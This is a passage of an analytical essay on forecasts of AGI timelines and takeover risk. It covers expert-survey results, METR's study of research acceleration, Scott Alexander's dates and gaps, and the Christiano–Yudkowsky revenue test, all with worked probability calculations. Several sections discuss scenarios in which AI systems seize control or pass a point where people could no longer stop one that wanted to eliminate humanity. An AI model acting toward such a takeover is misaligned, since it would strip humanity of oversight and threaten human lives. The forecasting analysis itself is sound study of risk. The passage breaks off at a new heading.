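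Events in 2026 support the institute on this point, at least for research. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new, workable solutions to difficult problems, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Household robots have not advanced in the same way. A world where AI excels at mathematics but robots are still clumsy fits the scenarios poorly, so panelists who agree about every fact in 2030 could still choose different scenarios.

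Neither side could settle whether the wording had influenced the answers, because the institute had asked only one version of the question. Wording can have an enormous effect. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and were shown examples, such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

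LEAP also asked how important AI would be by 2040 compared with past technologies, which covered a wider range of outcomes. In 2025 the experts gave a 15% chance that AI would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder, and a 32% chance that it would be at least a "technology of the millennium" such as the printing press.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But the question asked for a share of votes, and someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its wording after two readers, including the blogger titotal, raised the problem.

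Working back from a vote share to a probability requires two further numbers. Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share that would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The expected vote share is

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

so

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

If the panel would judge perfectly, a is 100%, b is 0%, and a vote share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If a is 90%, the probability is about 16% when b is 10% and about 4% when b is 20%. The institute didn't ask for a or b, and some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one superforecaster later admitted doing. So nobody can recover the experts' real probabilities from these answers.

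The institute chose this awkward design so that it could score the forecasts in 2030 by counting votes, even if people still disagree then about how fast progress has been. It also replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

A later survey asked for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes, which is much closer to what readers wanted to know. When the institute asked LEAP this question in February 2026, the median probability for rapid progress was 20%. A separate group of economists and AI experts, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, gave a median of 10%. The groups had different mixes of professions and answered at different times, and either difference could explain the gap.

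### When the panel expects AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

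Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so a forecaster has to multiply by the 80% before using them in a partition.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. (This treats the median answers as one person's, which is only roughly right.) The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 must be below 20%, and at least half of the 40% for 2050 falls after 2039. Given these dates, most of the danger is in AGI hard, unless an early AGI is much more likely to take over quickly than a late one. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance of a comparable milestone before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

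LEAP's definition accounts for some of that difference, because it requires a system to succeed in every occupation and most of a large panel to agree that it has. But the panel also seems to have underestimated progress in some areas. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in 2026.

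The panel's software forecast was also too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take a human about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Both cases are reasons to move LEAP's dates earlier, though neither provides much evidence about the many occupations where work is harder to check.

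In the new survey, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be as important as electricity by 2040, and another 35% that it would be more important. Among people who answered both this survey and the earlier one, the average estimate of AI's importance rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for experts and by 0.39 for superforecasters.

### Harm at each speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how the panel judged the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress separately. A catastrophe meant an AI-related event in which more than 10% of people died within five years. These are the median expert's answers.

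| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress raised the forecast risk of catastrophe fivefold for both 2050 and 2100, but it had a much smaller effect on forecasts of ordinary harm. Experts expected Americans to report $70 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2031 if progress was rapid, 52% more than the $46 billion they expected if it was slow. Panelists who disagreed about the size of the catastrophic risk often agreed that speed would increase it because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

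This way of asking avoids part of the overlap in the 2021 survey. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus in 2035, and AI systems seize control during the emergency. A respondent in 2021 had to decide whether to attribute this to misuse or to the AI systems, and might have counted it under both. A LEAP panelist only has to decide which scenario best described AI in 2030. Barring ties, exactly one scenario will be the panel's most common choice, so the event counts once, and the law of total probability gives the overall risk.

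The institute's summary has no figure for moderate progress, but it is reasonable to assume that the risk by 2050 lies somewhere between the 1% for slow and the 5% for rapid. The February 2026 medians, rounded so that they add up to 100%, are about 25% for slow, 55% for moderate and 20% for rapid. If the risk under moderate progress is 1%, the total is

0.25 × 1% + 0.55 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.8%.

If the answer for moderate progress is 5%, the total is 4%. The rapid scenario would contribute one percentage point either way, which is more than half of the lower total and a quarter of the higher one. To narrow the range, the institute would need to report the answer for moderate progress, the scenario the panel thinks most likely.

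None of these numbers is the probability of a fast takeover. AI systems could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and people could kill that many with AI while remaining in charge. "Rapid progress" describes how capable AI is in 2030, not whether it got there through a sudden jump. Differences between the scenarios may also not be due to the speed of progress alone, since a world with rapid progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways, such as how hard governments try to restrain AI companies.

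Asking about a total can help keep answers consistent. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated each respondent's ratio of AI-related risk to total risk, and the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Panelists still disagreed about what counted as AI risk. Some thought AI would be involved in almost any future catastrophe, while others considered dangers such as nuclear war largely separate.

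### If AI matched the best researchers

In August 2025 METR published a smaller study, with the Forecasting Research Institute, on whether automating AI research would speed it up. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

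The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had passed various tests of research ability. When they assumed AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. This assumption closed most of the gap between the groups, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose.

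A test result changes a forecast only if it is surprising. METR also asked about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Beating human scores on it hardly affected anyone's estimate, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. For a stronger test the same reasoning works in reverse. The overall probability of an acceleration can't be less than the part that comes through passing the test:

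P(acceleration) ≥ P(test passed) × P(acceleration | test passed)

A person who held the superforecasters' median views could give AI at most an 8/18, or 44%, chance of passing the month-long test in time.

The experts needed stronger evidence to change their minds. They thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. "Human parity" therefore covers more than one condition. An AI that outperforms people on month-long projects may still leave them with work that limits overall progress, as in the models where automation never reaches 100%.

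The last two-year period that counts toward the forecast starts in January 2027. In October 2026, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's systems were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate is based on benchmark scores rather than effective compute and covers only one company, but it suggests that progress would have to accelerate further almost immediately to reach a factor of three.

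Participants disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results.

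In the METR study, the two groups' estimates of the chance of an acceleration differed by a factor of two and a half, while their estimates for an extreme event differed by a factor of more than 36. The exact medians mean little, because there were so few participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, reports a similar pattern for the economy. Experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do, and less about how soon it will arrive. If the same is true of takeovers, better forecasts of when AGI will arrive won't resolve most of the disagreement about the total probability of a takeover.

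## Scott Alexander's chain of dates and gaps

People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how long they would then have to react. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the two separately. He forecast a date for AGI and then four "gaps", each running from AGI to a later change.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
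|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | AI actually does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No figure |
| Superhuman gap | AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, though it may be a different AI in each | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
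| Superintelligence gap | An AI with its own labs and factories could fit a century of technological progress into a year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| Gap to the point of no return | People would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

Alexander gave no 75% figure for diffusion because he thinks other changes will have made the idea obsolete by then. The dates apply only if there is no international pause on AI research and no catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

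Each of the four gaps is measured from AGI, so the date of an event is the date of AGI plus that event's gap. Adding the superhuman gap to the superintelligence gap would count the same years twice. The point of no return matters most for a takeover. AI might reach it by becoming able to eliminate humanity at once, or by controlling so much of the economy and government that people could no longer change course. The AI would also have to be able to run its own power stations and data centres afterwards. Reaching this point isn't itself a takeover, because an AI with that much power might not want to use it against people.

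If the probability is spread evenly between 2027 and 2034, about 39% of it falls before the end of 2031, the cutoff for AGI soon. Alexander's figures don't cover a non-AGI takeover, because every gap starts at AGI, although he thinks superhuman persuasion would be the easiest route to the point of no return.

### Where the numbers come from

Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, but that confusion, hallucination and a poor grasp of its own situation hold it back. He takes METR's time horizons as evidence that these weaknesses are shrinking fast enough for AGI to arrive towards the early end of his range. Otherwise he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, preferring Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland and colleagues have since moved to much earlier dates, so anyone who defers to them in the same way should now have a median earlier than 2034.

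Alexander based his estimate of the diffusion gap on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most jobs. He halved that figure because AI has spread faster so far. He attributed nearly all the probability of a gap longer than ten years to regulation. Readers' experience already varies widely. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a software team leader said a week's programming now took an hour of meetings and two hours of supervised AI work, while an employee of a state agency had seen no change in 18 months.

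Alexander expects the superhuman gap to be shorter because AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He cites chess and Go, where AI could beat everyone only a few years after its first wins against professionals. Crossing the whole human range took far longer, as Greenblatt pointed out to Byrnes.

Alexander called his figures for the point of no return a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". He thinks reaching that point probably takes either widespread superhuman AI or superintelligence that has spread to some unknown extent. Because he derived these figures from his estimates of other gaps, they add no independent evidence, and any mistakes in those estimates carry over.

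### One in sixteen

The essay started an argument about betting. One reader thought that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 committed Alexander to a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered him three-to-one odds. Others pointed out that this ignored the diffusion gap. One of them combined the two forecasts to get the chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030:

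25% × 25% = 1/16 = 6.25%.

Another reader also arrived at about 6% but wasn't sure that the odds multiply that way.

Multiplying the two published figures gives the chance of both only if the length of the gap is independent of the date of AGI. By the chain rule, the second factor must be the chance of a gap under three years *given* AGI by 2027, and Alexander didn't publish that number. The published figures are compatible with any chance of both from zero, if AGI by 2027 never led to a short gap, to 25%, if it always did. A conditional chance of 50%, for example, would give 12.5%.

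The product also omits some combinations of dates and gaps that meet the target. For example, if AGI arrives in mid-2029, a gap of up to a year and a half is still short enough. The table still assumes independence, spreads probability evenly between Alexander's figures, and places AGI's arrival in the middle of each year from 2028.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Time left until the end of 2030 | Chance of a gap that short | Product |
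|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | At least 3 years | At least 25% | 6.25% |
| In 2028 | 3.6% | 2.5 years | 21% | 0.74% |
| In 2029 | 3.6% | 1.5 years | 12.5% | 0.45% |
| In 2030 | 3.6% | 0.5 years | 4% | 0.15% |
| **Total** | | | | **7.6%** |

The true figure under independence would be slightly higher still, because an AGI that arrived in early 2027 would leave nearly four years. The 25% is a ceiling only on the chance of AGI by 2027 together with a gap under three years, so the chance of meeting the target could be higher because these other routes exist.

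Even a correct calculation might not settle the bet. One reply pointed out that the market for programmers had barely changed even though AI was writing more than 90% of code, so AI could do half of knowledge work without employment collapsing.

Alexander gives the same 25% and 50% figures for the point of no return as for diffusion, so the same assumptions also imply a chance of about 8% that AI passes the point of no return by the end of 2030.

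### Why early dates and short gaps go together

Alexander's own reasons make it hard to treat the dates and gaps as independent. He gives recursive self-improvement as the argument for an earlier AGI and for shorter superhuman and superintelligence gaps. It would shorten the diffusion gap too, because he expects a superintelligence to organise its own adoption. He also expects a shortage of computing power from about 2028, which he gives as a reason why AGI might come late and why the superhuman gap might be long.

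Both depend on how AI progress behaves when there is far more research talent than computing power. Nobody has observed this, and Alexander calls self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots in my model". He thinks it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or accelerate almost without limit. Whichever is true, it applies both before and after AGI.

Recursive self-improvement can have a large effect on the forecast date of AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a model by Ajeya Cotra that forecast the arrival of AGI by comparing the growth of computing power with guesses about how much AGI would need. When Tom Davidson of Forethought added recursive self-improvement to the model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Feedback strong enough to bring AGI forward by ten years would presumably speed up progress afterwards as well.

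Davidson (2026) made the connection explicit in November, in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings at Anthropic moved him strongly towards expecting earlier full automation of AI research, and moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion once that happens. He thought many people had missed this second update. He divided the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The evidence strengthened the first stage most, because the research labour supplied by AI had grown much more than he would have expected from the rise in benchmark scores.

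The middle stage, where computing power could limit progress, changed little. The speed-up came without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace.

A cap of that kind would weaken the link between dates and gaps, since AGI could arrive early and progress then stall. Alexander also allows for a stall caused by obstacles that appear only after AGI. Regulation can delay adoption however quickly AGI was built, and Kokotajlo has suggested that a late AGI might advance faster than an early one. On balance, the link is probably positive but far from perfect.

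It affects both ends of the combined forecast. Under independence, AGI by 2027 followed by a point of no return within three years has a probability of 6.25%. So does AGI after 2045 followed by a gap of more than 50 years, which would put the point of no return after 2095. If short gaps are twice as likely as usual after an early AGI, and long gaps twice as likely as usual after a late one, each of these combinations rises to 12.5%. The added probability comes from mixed cases, such as an AGI in 2027 that takes half a century to become dangerous. So multiplying Alexander's figures as they stand will give too little weight both to losing control within a few years and to the longest timelines.

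### Why the medians don't simply add up

Alexander's median date for AGI is 2034, and his median gap between AGI and the point of no return is ten years. Adding them gives 2044, but this may not be his median date for the point of no return, because medians, unlike means, can't always be added.

Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 0, 1 or 10 years. The median for each stage is one year, which suggests two years for the project. If the stages are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

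0, 1, 1, 2, 10, 10, 11, 11, 20.

The median is 10 because the total is short only when both stages are short. But if the two stages always take as long as each other, the only possible totals are 0, 2 and 20, and the median is 2.

| Total time | Chance if the stages are independent | Chance if they always match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 or 2 years | 3/9 | 1/3 |
| 10 or 11 years | 4/9 | 0 |
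| 20 years | 1/9 | 1/3 |

Matching the stages triples the chance of both extremes and empties most of the middle. The mean stays at 7⅓ years.

Alexander's forecast is similarly lopsided, with a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and the point of no return is longer than 50 years. If earlier AGI always came with a shorter gap, adding his figures directly would give a 25% chance of passing the point of no return by 2030, 50% by 2044 and 75% by 2095. If the date and gap are independent, and probability is again spread evenly between his figures, the chance by 2044 is about one in three. The same published figures can therefore give medians years apart, depending on how closely the date and gap are linked.

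Comparing medians has a similar problem. Alexander notes that his median superhuman gap (4 years) is shorter than his median diffusion gap (10 years) and infers that in most futures superhuman AI arrives before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. That doesn't follow from the medians alone. In his figures, the superhuman gap is under 10 years in 75% of futures and the diffusion gap is over 10 years in 50%, which guarantees only a 25% chance that the superhuman gap is shorter. He is probably right anyway, because the chance is about 60% if the gaps are independent.

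In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, superintelligence emerges around the same time, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. This scenario doesn't use the medians either. A single scenario avoids the problem of adding medians because its author has to imagine dates and gaps that fit together, but it doesn't come with a probability.

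### What the safety figures describe

After forecasting what AI could do, Alexander estimates what it would do. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return would want to wipe out humanity. He would raise this to 50% if companies took only the safety measures that ordinary business incentives encourage. If these first AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that they permanently curtail its potential in some other way.

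Alexander's 30% is conditional on avoiding the earlier danger, so the chain rule applies without adjustment.

| Outcome, given that AI crosses the point of no return | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs across want to eliminate humanity | 20% | 20% |
| They don't eliminate it, but its potential is permanently curtailed | 80% × 30% | 24% |
| Neither | 80% × 70% | 56% |

Adding 20% and 30% to get 50% would wrongly treat the second number as a share of all futures. The table equates wanting to eliminate humanity with doing it, which is reasonable here because by definition people could no longer stop such an AI.

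The total of 44% is the chance of a permanent disaster, which is broader than an AI takeover. Alexander's 30% covers partly misaligned AIs, AIs that faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values, and a bioweapon or nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. People remain in charge under such a regime, so it counts as no takeover in the partition. The chance of an AI takeover, given that AI crosses the point of no return, is therefore between 20% and 44%. Alexander's 30% includes nuclear war, but he assumed there would be none when he gave his dates, so anyone who combines the two parts of the forecast has to decide where to count it.

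These percentages are all conditional on reaching the point of no return. On the rough assumptions above, the chance of reaching it by the end of 2050 is about 41% if date and gap are independent and 53% if they are perfectly matched. Multiplying each by 20% gives about an 8% or 11% chance of an AI that wants to eliminate humanity and can't be stopped. Those figures include slow takeovers as well as fast ones.

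To separate the fast ones, it isn't enough to multiply 20% by the 25% chance of a gap under three years, which gives 5%. Alexander's main reason for going as low as 20% is that AI might solve the problem of aligning more powerful AI with human values before anything passes the point of no return. A short gap leaves less time for that. He also puts the difference between a good safety team with years to work and a mediocre one in a hurry at 20 percentage points. Suppose, then, that the risk is 35% when the gap is under three years and 15% when it is longer. The average is still 20%:

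0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 8.75% + 11.25% = 20%.

But short gaps now account for 8.75 percentage points instead of 5, or 44% of the danger instead of 25%. The 35% and 15% are invented, and only the direction of the adjustment comes from his argument.

Alexander handled a similar dependence himself when he considered a pause. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed one before AI crosses the point of no return. That might seem to cut the 20% to 12%, since 60% × 20% = 12%. He rejected the calculation, partly because a pause mostly postpones the danger and partly because pauses are likelier in futures that were already safer, where AI develops slowly and gives more warning. He thinks the risk is really a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it once the possibility of a pause is included, and rounds both to 20%. If those figures were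 22% and 18%, the risk in futures with a pause would be

(18% − 0.6 × 22%) / 0.4 = 12%.

The dates have no such correction and all assume that no pause happens. Alexander thinks a good pause could delay AGI by 20 to 50 years, enough to move an AGI expected in 2030 out of the "AGI soon" category and possibly past 2050.

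## AI revenue as a test between sudden and gradual takeoff

Most of the forecasters discussed so far changed their estimates when AI did better or worse on some measure of ability. In 2023 Paul Christiano, the main defender of gradual takeoff, suggested looking at AI revenue. He argued that most people in the debate agree growth will eventually be explosive, so they should compare their predictions of how large AI's effect on the economy will be before then. He set the start of explosive growth at the point when AI could double world output every year.

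On the gradual view, general-purpose AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before that point, while on the sudden view it earns less. Christiano didn't know how much less, so he used a range from $10 million a year, for a breakthrough by about ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just below the gradual view's figure.

"Gradual" here describes how much AI earns before growth explodes. A takeoff that is gradual in this sense can still end in a fast takeover. Evidence against a sudden takeoff therefore lowers the chance of a fast takeover by less than it lowers the chance of a sudden takeoff.

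### From revenue to odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in its odds form:

P(G | E) / P(S | E) = [P(G) / P(S)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | S)]

G is the gradual view, S is the sudden view, and E is the observation that AI revenue has reached some level without a takeoff. The first bracket holds the odds before the observation. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under the gradual view as under the sudden view.

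On the gradual view, revenue has to pass $1 billion on its way to tens of trillions, so P(E | G) is about 1. For the sudden view, Christiano spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in revenue is equally likely to be the one during which takeoff comes. There are six such steps between $10 million and $10 trillion, and $1 billion is two steps up. If the sudden view is true, there was a one-third chance of a takeoff before revenue got that far, so P(E | S) is 2/3 and the likelihood ratio is

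1 / (2/3) = 3/2.

At $100 billion, four of the six steps are gone. P(E | S) falls to 1/3, and the ratio is 3. For revenue of X dollars a year, anywhere within the range, the formula is

likelihood ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ X).

These factors are cumulative from the bottom of the scale, so a forecaster who already multiplied the odds by 3/2 at $1 billion should multiply them by 2 at $100 billion, not by 3.

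### Where revenue stood in 2026

A 2026 estimate put AI companies' revenue at about 0.4% of American GDP, or roughly $125 billion a year. That is 68% of the way up the scale and gives a factor of 3.2. Any total from $100 billion to $300 billion gives a factor between 3 and 4, so the exact figure matters little. Christiano had guessed about $1 billion for 2023 and thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and it did so sooner.

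According to Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three. With that estimate as a starting point, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of gradual takeoff.

| AI revenue reached without a takeoff | Odds, gradual to sudden | Chance of a sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| $1 billion a year | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| $100 billion a year | 6 to 1 | 14% |
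| $1 trillion a year | 12 to 1 | 8% |

The 14% is probably too low, because AI was already earning money in 2022. If Christiano's one-in-three estimate accounted for the first $1 billion of revenue, only the further factor of 2 applies, and the chance falls to 20% rather than 14%.

The result also depends heavily on the forecaster's starting probability. A factor of 3 update against sudden takeoff lowers a 90% forecast to 75%, but a 99.9% forecast only to 99.7%. Christiano responds to people who dismiss such small changes that ten factors of two are enough to bring 99.9% down to about 50%, so nobody can keep ignoring a couple of them every few years.

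Until a takeoff happens, revenue growth can only count against the sudden view. Christiano thinks this is unavoidable, though it looks unfair. If Alice expects the world to end at midnight and Bob expects it to end at a random moment before then, every hour that passes safely counts against Bob. But Bob could also be proved right at any moment, and the two possibilities balance. If the sudden and gradual views start at 50% each, the average probability of the sudden view stays at 50%, because there is a two-thirds chance that revenue reaches $100 billion without a takeoff, which lowers that probability to 25%, and a one-third chance that takeoff comes first, which raises it to 100%.

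The calculation compares only two views. A commenter pointed out to Christiano that the absence of AGI so far is equally good evidence for the view that AGI is impossible.

### What the sudden view predicts about money

Yudkowsky never accepted revenue as a measure of his view. In his 2021 discussions with Christiano, he said he cared much less about sums of money and found talk of GDP alien. His view allowed for an AI to end the world before any system with 90% of its technology had earned a trillion dollars, but didn't require this. He said he would have little right to be surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He also expected regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy, so low revenue might only show that companies weren't allowed to sell what they had built.

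Steven Byrnes, who also expects a sudden takeoff, made the same objection to the 2023 calculation in more detail. He thinks language models aren't an early form of AGI, so a belief about how suddenly AGI will arrive needn't imply anything about how much language models earn first. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. It would be silly to conclude that the law makes every half-life equally likely, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to become less confident in the law when somebody measures the real one.

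Byrnes is right that the even spread was Christiano's assumption and not a forecast by anyone who holds the sudden view. But even if the sudden view implies no prediction about revenue, applying the formula requires a value for P(E | S), which has to come from whatever else the person believes about technology and business. If those beliefs made $100 billion of revenue as likely as it was on the gradual view, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds between the two views. Byrnes argued along these lines about the first $1 billion. He thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn that much, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

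Christiano replied that some amount of AI revenue would have to count as evidence against a sudden takeoff. If AI transforms the world before AGI exists, he argued, the takeoff is gradual. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff must therefore expect AI revenue to level off, or takeoff to interrupt its growth, below about $10 trillion, a limit he was willing to raise to $100 trillion. How much today's revenue counts against their view depends on the revenue level at which they think this is most likely to happen.

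| Range over which the sudden view spreads revenue before takeoff | Factor at $1 billion | Factor at $100 billion | Factor at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row looks like a way of avoiding the test, and Christiano asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible but $10 trillion impossible. Still, Yudkowsky's remarks from 2021 put him nearer the bottom of the table than the top. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big deal over the next ten years without reaching AGI, and he suggested that chatbot companions might be a hundred-billion-dollar industry by then. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars of AI investment and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky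 called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Given these remarks, AI revenue in 2026 is weak evidence against him, while revenue in the trillions would be strong evidence.

That test may come soon, since revenue will grow from $125 billion to $1 trillion in less than two years if it keeps tripling every year. A takeoff that began in 2027 would also count against the gradual view, because revenue would almost certainly still be far below the tens of trillions of dollars that Christiano described. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to be able to do all of AI research that year.

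### A medal on the other side

Besides revenue, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021 Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that this would happen by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Two systems based on language models reached that standard in 2025.

Christiano had written that such a result might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%. In odds, that is a factor of 7/3 towards sudden takeoff, slightly more than the factor of 2 that revenue growth from $1 billion to $100 billion gives the gradual view. Starting from his 30%, the two together give

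(7/3) × 2 × (3/7) = 2,

or odds of 2 to 1 for gradual takeoff and a 33% chance of a sudden one. So he would be roughly back where he started. This treats the medal and the revenue as separate pieces of evidence, although better language models produced both.

Some people think the combination of capable AI and modest economic change favours Yudkowsky's view that takeoff will be sudden. They say that anyone in 2021 who had seen the AI of 2026 would have expected far more economic change than has happened, and that life may keep looking normal until it changes suddenly. One reply is that AI revenue of 0.4% of GDP, tripling every year, isn't small. Both points seem fair, since AI earns much less than its abilities would have suggested, but much more than a sudden takeoff started by a small group's breakthrough would have required.

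### The basement and the rich company

The calculation treats sudden takeoff as one hypothesis, but that hypothesis covers at least two very different scenarios. In one, a small, obscure project finds a method that others missed and overtakes everyone. In another, a leading AI company automates its own research, and a software intelligence explosion follows.

A sudden takeoff by an obscure project was most plausible while AI was a small business. Christiano argues that large jumps are easier where few people have looked for improvements, and he attributes much of the jump in computer Go to a change from lone programmers to a large team at DeepMind. Once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a technology, they have usually found the easy improvements, and an outsider has to beat all of them at once. This scenario therefore becomes less likely with each year that AI revenue grows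 and no such project takes off.

A software explosion inside a company requires a lot of money to pay for the chips that run the automated researchers and for their experiments. In 2026 that money comes from customers and from investors who expect more customers. The sudden view therefore predicts high revenue in the years before takeoff, so high revenue is about as likely on that view as on the gradual one. Whether the explosion then happens depends on how quickly research improves AI and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and sales figures are weak evidence about both.

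Suppose a forecaster initially assigns 50% to gradual takeoff, 25% to an obscure project and 25% to an explosion inside a rich company. AI revenue then reaches $100 billion.

| | Before | Likelihood of $100 billion without a takeoff | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual takeoff | 50% | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Obscure project | 25% | 1/3 | 8.3% | 10% |
| Explosion inside a rich company | 25% | 1 | 25% | 30% |

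The products add up to 83.3%, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the obscure project falls by more than half. The company explosion becomes slightly more likely but stays exactly half as likely as gradual takeoff. The chance of a sudden takeoff of either kind falls from 50% to 40%. Applying the factor of 3 to sudden takeoff as a whole would have cut it to 25%.

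The likelihood of high AI revenue may be above 1/3 even if an obscure project ends up building the decisive AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane came from outside the main effort to build better vehicles, however much other people were spending on transport. He argued that the decisive AI prototype could also come from outside the main effort, even if a trillion dollars went into AI research. Byrnes expects something similar. He thinks the missing algorithm is probably 5 to 25 years away, so he had good reason to expect language models to earn a great deal in the meantime. High revenue is therefore evidence mainly against the view that an obscure project would succeed early.

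The same revenue can even raise the probability of "AGI soon". Christiano took the rapid growth in AI's abilities, revenue and investment as evidence that deep learning can automate real cognitive work. By 2023 it had moved him from 25% to 50% on whether scaling up deep learning would transform the world soon. Suppose a forecaster makes that change to the chance of early AGI, and also lowers the chance that a sudden takeoff follows from 33% to 25%, as in the $1 billion step. The chance of early AGI with a sudden takeoff goes from

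0.25 × 33% ≈ 8% to 0.50 × 25% = 12.5%.

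## What a large share in one pathway says about shared assumptions

A shared assumption is a claim that, if true, would change the probability of several pathways, or of several steps in one argument. Forecasts for different pathways often rest on such assumptions, so one observation can change several forecasts. For example, high AI revenue makes an obscure project's sudden breakthrough less likely and early AGI more likely. A forecaster who puts most of the probability in one pathway has often relied on a shared assumption without stating it.

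### One assumption behind 16, 5 and 2 per cent

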